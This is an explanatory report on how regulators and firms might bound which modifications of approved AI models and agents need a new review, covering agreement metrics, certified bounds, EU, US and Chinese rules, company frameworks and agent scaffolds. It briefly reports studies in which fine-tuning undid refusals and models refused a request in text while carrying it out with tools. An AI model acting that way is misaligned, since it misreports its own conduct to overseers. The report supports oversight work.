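D is the set of questions and |D| is their number. The first sum runs over each question x in D, and the second over each option o in O(x), the set of options for that question. The probabilities that models 1 and 2 give to an option are p₁(o) and p₂(o). The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models with the same average accuracy would reach:

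c_exp = p̄₁ · p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · (1/|D|) Σₓ 1/(|O(x)| − 1)

Here p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that each model gives to the correct option, and |O(x)| is the number of options. The first term covers agreement on the correct option. The second covers agreement on a wrong one, on the assumption that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly. (The Joint Research Centre study misprints the last denominator as |O(x) − 1|.)

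Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with options A and B. The correct answers are A and then B.

| | Question 1: A / B | Question 2: A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| Model 2 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.4 |

For question 1, the agreement is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. For question 2 it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, so c_obs = 0.61. Model 1 gives the correct options an average of (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, and model 2 also averages 0.55. With two options per question, c_exp = 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and

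κₚ = (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.21.

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and values near 1 mean almost complete agreement. The result is only 0.21 even though both models prefer A both times, because neither is certain. Comparing model 1 with an exact copy of itself gives a c_obs of 0.75 and a κₚ of only about 0.49, so a fixed pass mark such as 0.8 would reject an unchanged variant. The overseer should either set the mark relative to the reference version's agreement with itself or use the simpler form of CAPA, which gives probability 1 to each model's chosen answer. The simpler form also works for models whose makers do not disclose probabilities.

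### When scores and answers disagree

Suppose the reference version and a variant each answer 80 of 100 equally difficult four-option questions correctly, but they never miss the same question. Their capability scores are identical, so the L1 distance is 0, yet they agree on only 60 questions. The simpler form of CAPA gives c_exp = 0.8² + 0.2²/3 ≈ 0.653 and κₚ = (0.60 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) ≈ −0.15. The negative value means that the variant resembles the reference version less than an unrelated model of the same accuracy would.

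Two models can also differ in capability while giving mostly the same answers. Suppose both answer 60 easy questions correctly and give the same wrong answers to the 30 hardest, but only the variant correctly answers the ten of medium difficulty. Its capability level has risen by a whole step, yet the two models agree on 90 of the 100 questions and κₚ is about 0.81. A check on answers might pass this variant, but a check on capabilities would show that it can do a new kind of task.

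Fine-tuning often changes a model's answers even when its score stays about the same. Usama and Qadir audited ten public fine-tunes and found that 6–14% of answers had changed, while net accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points. Their own medical version of Qwen2.5-7B became 1.1 points more accurate outside medicine, but 7.7% of its non-medical answers switched between right and wrong. The hospital's cardiology version could pass an average-accuracy test and still give worse answers about antibiotics.

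Usama and Qadir turn the count of changed answers into a formal test. Before training, the developer commits to a description of the questions on which answers may change, and publishes a digital fingerprint of it so that nobody can change the description later. After training, the original and trained models answer a sample of other questions, and a statistical test shows whether the true share of changed answers is below a limit. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A variant with no changes outside its scope needs 172 questions to pass at a limit of 2%. Six anchored variants passed at a limit of 5% after 200 to 1,750 questions, but no ordinary LoRA variant passed at that limit.

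An average can hide a large change in a narrow set of answers. One model trained on false facts changed only 5.3% of its answers outside the intended scope, but about 90% of those on closely related facts. The hospital firm should therefore set separate limits for subjects such as drug interactions and allergies.

Free text is harder to compare than multiple-choice answers. Even grouping the same requests differently on the server changed 0.7–0.9% of the original models' multiple-choice answers, because of small rounding differences. In open-ended chat, regrouping changed the substance of 11–21% of responses, and no variant could pass the test. For discharge summaries, the firm might extract the decisions, such as each drug and dose, and compare those instead of the wording.

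### Safeguards, uses and users

Safeguards include the model's own refusals and any filters around it. Measuring refusals takes a few hundred dangerous requests per variant and a person or another model to judge the answers. When Usama and Qadir gave their medical versions 720 unsafe prompts, the decision to refuse or answer changed on 1.4–2.1% of them, while regrouping alone changed it on 0.3–1.0%. The effect is small compared with that in the medical models in the previous section, possibly because this training taught only the letters of correct answers.

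The overseer can more easily check that the firm has kept its filters on, but a filter may let through harmful answers that the original model would never have written.

Intended use is easy to write down. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, but the hospital's versions do. Use also affects how much an error matters. Hacker and Holweg contrast a model that writes a birthday poem with one that gives mental health advice, though both could use much the same technology. But nothing in the weights restricts a model to its permitted use. A doctor can ask the discharge-summary tool for a diagnosis, and the overseer will find out only from logs or complaints.

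Software can enforce part of the limit by sending only suitable requests to the variant and the rest to the reference version, so answers to the rest stay the same. In the arrangement Usama and Qadir considered, the sorting model recognized only 63–77% of in-scope requests, and the variants lost 10–25% of their intended effect. A hospital might accept that loss for a safety-critical tool. The firm can also restrict users by login, for example to clinicians, but clinicians can miss errors too, so the variant still needs testing.

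### Proving a bound in advance

All the behavioural checks above come after training. An overseer would prefer a proof that no fine-tune within a given limit can change behaviour by more than a given amount. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique for producing such a proof and doubted that one would appear soon. Researchers have since produced such proofs, but only for small models or small parts of larger ones.

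*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a lower and an upper limit for each weight, so that every model within those limits meets a chosen standard. The developer can then train on any data by any method, as long as they move the final weights back within the limits.

Suppose a single-layer classifier multiplies two inputs, 3 and 2, by the weights 1.0 and −0.5, adds the results, and flags a message as hateful if the total is above zero. Here the total is 3 − 1 = 2. If each weight may move by up to 0.2, the total can change by at most 0.2 × (3 + 2) = 1, so it stays between 1 and 3 and the message is flagged whatever the new training data was. In a deeper network, the calculation for the next layer must cover every value between 1 and 3 as well as changes in that layer's own weights. The ranges widen with each layer until they prove very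 little, so the weights in the early layers may have to stay almost fixed to keep the ranges useful.

The proof requires a bounded measure, such as accuracy, and test examples drawn independently from the situations in which the standard must hold. Because the sample is finite, the proof also needs a safety margin, which is √(ln 20 / 10,000), or about 1.7 percentage points, for 5,000 examples at 95% confidence. The calculated worst-case error rate on the sample must therefore be 8.3% or less to prove an error rate below 10%. The basic method also assumes that each activation function, which transforms a layer's output, only rises as its input rises. The functions in Llama and Qwen models do not meet this condition, although Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention ways to relax it.

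They tested the method on a small image network with two convolutional layers and on the final classifier of a larger one, ResNet18. For language, they certified a single linear layer that classified hate speech or sentiment from the output of a frozen language model. The guarantees were useful in these cases, but a guarantee for one layer of a classifier covers far less than a guarantee for a model that writes discharge summaries would have to.

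Chen and colleagues have a bound that applies to a full language model and any fine-tuning data. It depends only on the length L of the weight change, and it covers a version of the model with random noise of size σ added to its weights. If that noisy model scores p on a safety test before fine-tuning, it will afterwards score at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established a score of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. The guaranteed score falls to 0.61 at a length of 0.003 and to 0.24 at 0.006. These are tiny distances. If each of the model's roughly 7.6 billion weights moved by one millionth, the length would be about 0.087 and the guarantee would be practically zero. Chen and colleagues themselves describe the bound as loose. For models of this size, the doubt expressed in the Joint Research Centre study still holds, and the overseer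 has to rely on tests.

### A layered boundary

No single parameter is enough, so the hospital's boundary could combine several, and a variant would have to satisfy all of them. Limits on training rule out large departures with little effort, and behavioural tests detect the harmful changes that those limits allow. Some changes should always require a new review because they undermine the comparison with the reference version or the reasons for approving the family.

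The firm and the overseer would need pilot runs to set the numerical limits. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend varying one feature of a modification, such as quantizing to 8, 6 and 4 bits, and measuring how much the capability profile changes each time. A feature that predicts the change well can serve as a limit. The shift in answer probabilities on questions outside the intended job is a promising candidate. Across 256 variants, Usama and Qadir found a rank correlation of 0.94 between this shift and the share of changed answers. The firm could measure the shift on its own questions and discard poor variants before running the full tests.

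The values below are illustrations for the hospital family.

| Layer | Parameter | Possible rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited beforehand | Base model | One exact version | File fingerprint |
| Limited beforehand | Data | The hospital's own discharge records, in an agreed format | Source records and a sample read by a clinician |
| Limited beforehand | Method | LoRA with a set rank and learning rate, anchored to the reference version | Training code and logs |
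| Limited beforehand | Compute | At most 10¹⁹ operations | Calculation from model size and tokens |
| Limited beforehand | Use and users | Drafts that a clinician signs | Logins and sampled requests |
| Measured afterwards | Capabilities | L1 distance of at most 1.0, with no ability falling by more than 0.3 | Same tests on the variant and the reference version |
| Measured afterwards | Answers | At most 5% of decisions changed outside the intended job, with separate limits for critical subjects | Paired answers to new questions |
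| Measured afterwards | Safeguards | Refusal of dangerous requests no more than two points below the reference version | Requests in the ward's own format, with a sample judged by people |
| Always excluded | Origin | Distillation into another model, or merging with an outside one | Training records and file comparison |
| Always excluded | Safeguards | Removal of a filter or of clinician sign-off | Configuration records |
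| Always excluded | Purpose | Diagnosis, or direct use by patients | Contracts and access logs |
| Always excluded | Tools | Any tool that writes to a patient's record | Permission settings |

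## How current AI rules treat modified models

A boundary like the hospital firm's avoids new reviews only if the law recognizes it. Several current rules let a developer change a model without a new review, but they differ widely on which changes qualify. Within the EU's AI Act alone, one set of rules covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as the discharge-summary tool, and another covers general-purpose models, such as the base model inside that tool.

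### Planned changes to high-risk systems

The Act's heaviest duties on AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because Annex III lists their purpose, such as hiring, education or law enforcement. Others are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the company that markets it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on data, accuracy, human oversight and other matters.

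Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system goes on sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A change that the provider planned and assessed at the start is therefore not a substantial modification, so the first assessment can cover later changes. Article 43(4) makes this explicit for systems that keep learning in use, provided the technical documentation describes the changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) adds that such changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

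The hospital firm retrains its versions on its own machines and releases new files. Because the versions do not learn in use, the firm would have to rely on the broader wording of Article 3(23). That wording seems to cover planned retraining, but it does not say how specific a plan must be. Annex IV requires a detailed description of predetermined changes and of the technical solutions that keep the system compliant. It does not expressly require a frozen reference version or a non-inferiority margin.

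Schnurr illustrates the difficulty with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, not just entry-level ones.
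- It retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, and accuracy changes significantly.

Whether a retrained model needs a new assessment depends largely on what the first one covered. If the vendor planned for regular retraining and assessed how far error rates might diverge between groups, a retrained model within those limits needs no new assessment. The same retraining might require one if the vendor assessed only the original model.

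Providers therefore have good reason to make the first assessment broad, which Schnurr describes as a strategic choice. A broad assessment costs more at the start but reduces the need for later ones. The choice also affects customers, because under Article 25 a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider. If the vendor's plan covers changes to the scoring weights, the retailer can adjust them freely. Otherwise, adjusting them may give the retailer a provider's duties.

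An independent assessor could refuse a plan that is too broad, but many providers will not have an assessor. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. A vendor of hiring software can write its own boundary and assess itself against it, and an authority might not look at the result until something has gone wrong. Medical devices in the high-risk class get an outside assessment, so the incentive to stretch the boundary should do less harm there.

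A change outside the plan does not always require the provider to start again. Schnurr traces the idea of substantial modification to the *Blue Guide*, the European Commission's handbook on product rules. Under the guide, a provider need not repeat tests on aspects of the product that the change does not affect. This is a sensible way to save work on ordinary machinery, but it is harder to apply to a fine-tuned model. Training on medical questions can change answers about law, and the provider may not know which aspects the change has affected until it has run the tests again.

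The hospital firm's tool may not be high-risk. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, note that the same base model may face only transparency duties in an administrative role, but become regulated medical-device software when it gives advice about a particular patient. A tool that summarizes what doctors have already decided could count as administrative. If a later version recommended doses, the change of purpose could make it high-risk, even if the weights barely changed.

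### Postponed dates and missing guidance

These rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The July regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the starting date to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

It also clarified an exemption for older systems. A high-risk system on sale before the relevant date is exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly. If the provider has lawfully sold at least one unit by then, the provider can keep selling others of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

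The exemption in Article 111(2) gives providers a reason not to change their products. A firm that puts a diagnostic tool on sale in July 2028 can keep selling it unchanged, but a significant improvement in September would require full compliance, including a conformity assessment. The article refers to "significant changes" in design and makes no exception for changes the provider had planned. It is also unclear whether forty fine-tuned versions of one model share a "type and model", so a firm with a large family might have to show that each version was on sale before the deadline.

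Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that on May 19, 2026, the Commission released draft guidelines on a related question, which systems count as high-risk. In June, Schnurr still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming. He recommends that they distinguish between changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the human oversight arrangements, and that they list both examples that qualify and examples that do not, as existing EU guidance on medical software does. He also recommends adding numerical thresholds to the criteria where feasible. His paper belongs to a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all have an interest in predictable rules, though the recommendations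 seem reasonable.

Technical standards are late too. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. For now, a provider planning changes has to decide for itself how to show that a future version will remain accurate and robust enough.

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

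A downstream developer that modifies a general-purpose AI model may become the provider of a new model, depending mainly on how much training compute the modification uses. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at more than a third of the original model's training compute. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission describes such cases as exceptional and expects most fine-tuning to stay below this threshold.

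Downstream developers often do not know how much compute training the original model took. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the fallback thresholds for such cases. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². For the hospital firm's 70-billion-weight base model, the fallback would be about 1/63 of the threshold calculated from the true compute, but the firm's planned fine-tune would still use only about 1/8,000 of the fallback amount.

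For most models, even a developer that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification, including the new training data, and not the whole model. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model does too, so the developer must also notify the Commission and carry out the Act's risk assessments and safety measures.

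The rule does not apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another summary by the law firm, explains that any further development by that provider, including fine-tuning for a special purpose, is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. If the provider produced the forty hospital versions itself, they would all count as one model, even if it used far more than a third of the original compute. The provider would still have to keep its documentation up to date.

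When a modification falls below the threshold, it is unclear who is responsible for it. Orrick reads the guidelines as leaving responsibility with the original provider, but the Act does not require downstream developers to tell that provider about their changes, so the provider has to obtain the information by contract. This is difficult for open models, because a provider that adds restrictive licence terms can lose its open-source exemptions. The guidelines also do not specify whether several small modifications are added together when applying the one-third threshold.

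Rebranding a model may be more likely to make a company its provider than a small fine-tune. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that puts its own brand on a general-purpose model should become its provider, by analogy with the rule for high-risk systems. In their example, Prompt Company would take on provider duties if it called the model "PromptCompany-GPT", but not if it used a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT". Such a rule is easy to follow, but it doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

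The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It treats a third of the compute only as an indication of significant change, so a smaller modification could in principle count. In practice, a downstream developer well below that threshold has little reason to expect a review.

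### Adding a scan of consequences

Hacker and Holweg wrote in response to an April 2025 draft of the guidelines, which already contained the one-third rule. They consider three ways to decide whether a modification is substantial. The first is to treat every fine-tune as potentially substantial until tests show that the model's risks have not materially changed. This fits the Act's focus on risk, but many downstream developers could not afford it. The second, which the Commission chose, is to treat small modifications as insubstantial. This is cheap and predictable but does not account for the evidence that small changes can do serious harm. The third, which Hacker and Holweg propose, keeps the compute threshold and adds "consequence scanning", a structured search for harm the modification might cause. A developer would become a provider if the modification crossed the threshold or the scan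 found major risks.

The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to find weak points in a product or process. The analyst lists the ways the product or process could fail and considers how severe each failure would be, how often it might occur and how easily someone would detect it. The hospital firm might list a summary that omits a penicillin allergy. This failure would be severe, probably rare, and hard to notice because the text still reads well. The firm would then ask whether fine-tuning had made it more likely.

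The table applies both rules to cases from Hacker and Holweg's paper, assuming any training uses less than a third of the original compute.

| Modification | Compute rule alone | Compute rule plus scan |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving documents from an ordinary company archive | No new provider | No new provider |
| Retrieving documents from a nuclear oversight agency | No new provider | Probably a new provider |
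| Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data | No new provider | Usually no new provider |
| Fine-tuning on news reports, after which the model falsely accuses a named professor of a crime | No new provider | New provider |
| Fine-tuning on hate speech | No new provider | New provider |
| Instructions that tell the model to deceive users | No new provider | Possibly a new provider |

The compute rule's main weakness is that it gives the same result in every row. Retrieval and written instructions involve no retraining, so no compute threshold could cover them. The hate-speech case is the most persuasive because, without the scan, the AI Act might not require anyone to assess the new model's risks. A chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, and the original provider did not do the fine-tuning.

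Hacker and Holweg think that not every serious danger should make someone a model provider. In their example of the maintenance assistant with outdated manuals, the tests in the Act's systemic-risk rules would probably miss the error, because they would often check the assistant's answers against the same manuals. The fault lies in how the company built the system, so Hacker and Holweg would leave it to liability law and the rules on high-risk systems. They would add model duties to a retrieval system only where the consequences could be catastrophic.

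The scan works best when the danger is visible in the data or the instructions. It would probably have caught the ten harmful examples that undid GPT-3.5's refusals, but might have missed the medical fine-tune in *SafeTune*, which was trained on ordinary consultations. Hacker and Holweg recognize that small fine-tunes can have unexpected effects and cite emergent misalignment as a reason for the scan. But a search for foreseeable consequences cannot reliably find an effect that surprised the researchers who discovered it. The scan would also need to include safety tests of the finished variant, which would bring back part of the burden that Hacker and Holweg hoped to avoid.

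Their definition of an insubstantial change is also too broad for an envelope. They would accept a modification that worsens one kind of risk if it reduces several others that matter more for the intended purpose. A cardiology version that makes fewer dosing errors but more readily explains how to poison someone might pass. The hospital firm's boundary avoids this with its separate limits.

Another problem is that the downstream developer would run the scan itself, and a finding of major risk would bring it new duties. Hacker and Holweg themselves advise companies to organize their work to avoid provider status. An overseer who adopted the test would need at least to see the scan's results and spot-check some of them. For a family of variants, the firm could scan the envelope once for the worst that any permitted dataset or instruction could do, then run a shorter check on each version.

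### Reference models in the EU's Code of Practice

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which developers can voluntarily use to show compliance with the AI Act, comes closer to testing behaviour. Its safety and security chapter, from July 2025, applies to models with systemic risk. A developer that has signed the chapter can do less for a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison is made separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons.

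To serve as a safe reference for a given risk, a model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report on it.
2. The developer has enough insight into the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for the developer's own models and for those where it has all the information needed for state-of-the-art tests, including the weights.
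3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's systemic risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. The developer cannot reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
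3. There are no known differences in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think that it has increased.

If the developer lacks information about the reference model, it must allow a wider safety margin. A model that meets the conditions for a risk does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If it meets them for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly safety report updates that the chapter otherwise requires for a developer's most capable models.

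These conditions work well for distilled or quantized models because a smaller copy will usually score no higher than the original. They are less reliable for fine-tuned models because the benchmarks test for greater ability, while the medical models in the earlier studies mostly kept their abilities and lost some of their refusals. The condition on tendencies and safeguards should exclude such a model, but it covers only known differences, and a developer that never tests refusals after fine-tuning might not know of any.

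The option of using a model from before the chapter's publication as the reference is another weak point, because such a model may never have gone through the full assessment. A new model could then qualify by being no worse than one that nobody has assessed to the Code's standard. The condition on reasonable grounds for concern gives some protection, but for a hospital family, an overseer would do better to insist on a reference version with complete results.

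The chapter also requires a developer to update its report on a model already on the market if more training, new tools or more computing time per answer materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. This requirement depends on how a change affects the safety argument, which is more relevant than compute but much harder for an outsider to check.

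### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires disclosure instead of approval. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer.

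The law does not define a substantial modification. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modification is large enough to need a new report. This resembles an envelope whose boundary the developer sets without needing anyone's approval. Outsiders can compare the published boundary with what the developer does, but a vague criterion such as "a meaningful change in capability" would make that comparison difficult.

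The law would not cover the hospital firm, because the firm's fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations. The law therefore barely covers the largest group of variants, those other companies make from a frontier developer's model.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. This would have closed a gap left by thresholds based only on compute, because a distilled model can inherit much of the original model's ability with a small share of the compute. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 is a later law of the same general type. All three laws focus on the largest developers, so none gives a hospital supplier a way to get a family of models approved in advance.

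### Filing and registration in China

China separates the approval of a model from the approval of services built on it. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, if the service could influence public opinion. If an application directly calls a model that has already been through this process, its operator can usually complete a simpler registration with a local office instead. The national regulator had accepted 302 filings by the end of 2024, and local offices registered 105 applications during that year.

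Filing involves testing the model under a technical standard from February 2024. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions for generated content, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs a separate bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample. A provider that builds on another company's base model must choose one that has been through filing.

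For applications that don't change the model's weights, this works like a family approval, because the regulator examines the model once and later services rely on the result. A service qualifies only if it "directly calls" the filed model, so a company that fine-tunes the model may need a full filing of its own. This distinction is easy to understand, and it makes sense to require new tests for new weights. But the rule handles changes to instructions and tools less well, though these can also make a safe model dangerous. The tests also concentrate on unlawful, discriminatory and politically sensitive content, so a service that passes them could still give poor medical advice.

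### Triggers in company safety frameworks

AI companies have also written rules for when a changed model needs another safety evaluation. Early versions set numerical thresholds, mostly based on "effective compute", which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, a model trained using that method with the original amount of computation has twice the effective compute.

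| Company | Early trigger for a new evaluation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (December 2023) | Every twofold increase in effective compute |
| Google DeepMind (May 2024) | Aim of every sixfold increase, and every three months of progress in fine-tuning |
| Anthropic (October 2024) | A fourfold increase in risk-relevant areas, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |

The time limits were a useful addition because they applied even when no single change was large. A developer that released a slightly better version every week would still have to test again after a few months. The limits were less useful against sudden changes. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code takes hours and almost no compute, so none of these triggers would have required a test of the result.

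Later frameworks rely more on judgement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covered every new frontier model the company planned to release, as well as incremental updates and distilled models with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It also required another review of an existing model when a significant change in how people could use it meant the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applied. Such changes included releasing the weights and letting customers fine-tune the model. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 called for another assessment when a later version had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. In February 2026, Anthropic moved towards risk reports every three to six months that cover its models together.

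The newer triggers can cover changes that use little compute, but an outsider can no longer work out whether the developer has crossed the threshold. The developer will also notice an "unexpectedly" large gain only if it has already run some tests. And because the companies designed these frameworks for catastrophic risks, most of their triggers apply to models that have become more capable. A hospital's overseer would also need a trigger for a model that has become less careful without becoming more capable.

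OpenAI's rule about customer fine-tuning is probably the most useful of these for approving a family. It calls for a review when the company opens a model to modification, before any customer has made a variant. Reviewers can consider what customers might do within the service's limits, such as which data they may upload and which filters stay on. The hospital firm could ask for such a review of its base model, but it would still need its own tests for errors that matter on a ward, such as those involving allergies and doses.

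## Agent configurations and combined systems

Connecting the hospital firm's discharge-summary model to the prescribing system would not change the model's weights, so only the boundary's ban on tools that write to a patient's record would prevent the connection. An envelope for agents needs many more limits of this kind, because the software around a model affects both its capabilities and its safety.

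### How much the scaffold matters

A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives a model its instructions, runs the tools the model calls, and decides what happens between steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using the same questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third makes a plan before carrying it out. Changing only the scaffold changed accuracy by up to 28 percentage points, with the largest difference for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. The researchers had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but on those questions the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the structured scaffolds.

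*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects larger gaps from public results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another, and GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12%. Teams with different budgets built these scaffolds, so the results don't show which component caused the gaps.

Some tests are less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks and found that the scaffold mainly affected cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) ranked the same models under different scaffolds and found that agreement between the rankings ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark, with wide uncertainty, to 0.85 on another. A scaffold could also change which tasks an agent solved without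 improving its overall score, so an overseer should compare agents task by task, as with fine-tuned models.

Giving a model tools can also change its safety results. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a chatbot that had no violations without tools had violation rates as high as 85% with them. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found a much smaller effect, with failures to refuse rising by 5.7 percentage points on average and from 13.6% to 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

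A model may also refuse a request in words and carry it out anyway. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and found that behaviour with tools did not match the refusal in text for up to 66% of the requests refused in chat. A safety test based only on the agent's replies would count some of these cases as passes.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models and found that the effect of scaffolding on safety varied with the benchmark. On one benchmark, the only significant change among 24 combinations of model and configuration was an improvement. An overseer therefore can't estimate an agent's score by subtracting a standard amount for tools from the model's chat score. The firm has to test each agent in the scaffold that the hospital will use.

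### A limit for each part

An overseer can write a limit for every part of an agent configuration, and most of the checks are cheap.

| Part | Possible limit | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One dated version with fixed settings | Version label in each log entry, and a fixed set of questions rerun every week |
| Instructions | An approved text with a few fields that a clinic may fill in | Fingerprint of the text and a list of allowed values |
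| Tools | Named tools, each in one version with one description | Attempts to call other tools |
| Permissions | Which records the agent may read or change, and how much it may spend | Attempts to exceed each limit |
| Memory | What the agent may store, for how long, and which other agents may read it | Inspection of the stored data, and tests with and without it |
| Number of agents | A maximum number and a list of which agents may exchange messages | Central register of agents, and message logs |
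| Human checkpoints | Which actions need approval, and from whom | Approval logs, including time taken and share rejected |

The model version is harder to check when the model runs on its maker's servers, because the firm can't fingerprint the file and has to rely on the maker's label. If the answers to the weekly questions shift more than usual, the firm should ask the maker what has changed.

Limiting the number of tools is a poor way to limit what an agent can do. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority points out in its guidance for organisations that use agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), that an agent with access to a computer and browser can do anything a person could do with them. That access could let an agent do more than twenty narrow tools would. The description of each tool also matters, because the model reads it along with its instructions.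 *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) treats these descriptions as a safety risk in their own right.

IMDA recommends that the surrounding system enforce limits on an agent's permissions. An access control blocks a forbidden tool call even if the model ignores a written instruction not to use the tool. One of IMDA's case studies is a payroll agent at the Hong Kong company Terminal 3. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the maximum total payment. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Salaries and bank details never reach the model, so nobody can trick it into revealing them.

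Human checkpoints can weaken while the configuration stays the same. A clinician who has approved 500 correct bookings may stop reading them. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few changes and very quick responses may mean they are approving actions without checking them. A low rejection rate could also mean that the agent makes few mistakes, so the firm might occasionally insert a wrong request and see whether the clinician notices.

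### Six changes to a scheduling agent

Suppose the hospital firm also sells an agent that schedules outpatient appointments, and an overseer has approved it with the following envelope:

- The agent runs on one named model version.
- It has four tools, which read the clinic calendar, book or move appointments, reserve rooms and book interpreters.
- It can spend at most $500 a day, and the payment system enforces this cap.
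- Staff must be able to undo every action within 24 hours at no cost. When the agent moves an appointment, the calendar therefore holds the old slot for a day.
- Its instructions are fixed, except for fields that contain opening hours and appointment lengths.

The firm now proposes six changes. "Inside" means the firm may release the change without a new review once the agent passes the agreed tests.

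| Proposed change | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enter new opening hours for a clinic | Inside | The approved text has a field for them |
| Lower the spending cap to $300 | Inside | The agent can do less than before |
| Remove the room tool for a clinic with fixed rooms | Inside | The remaining tools are all on the list |
| Move to a newer version of the model | Outside | The envelope names one version |
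| Add a tool that texts patients | Outside | The tool is new, and nobody can unsend a text |
| Keep using the interpreter tool after the agency starts charging for cancellations | Outside | Undoing a booking now costs money |

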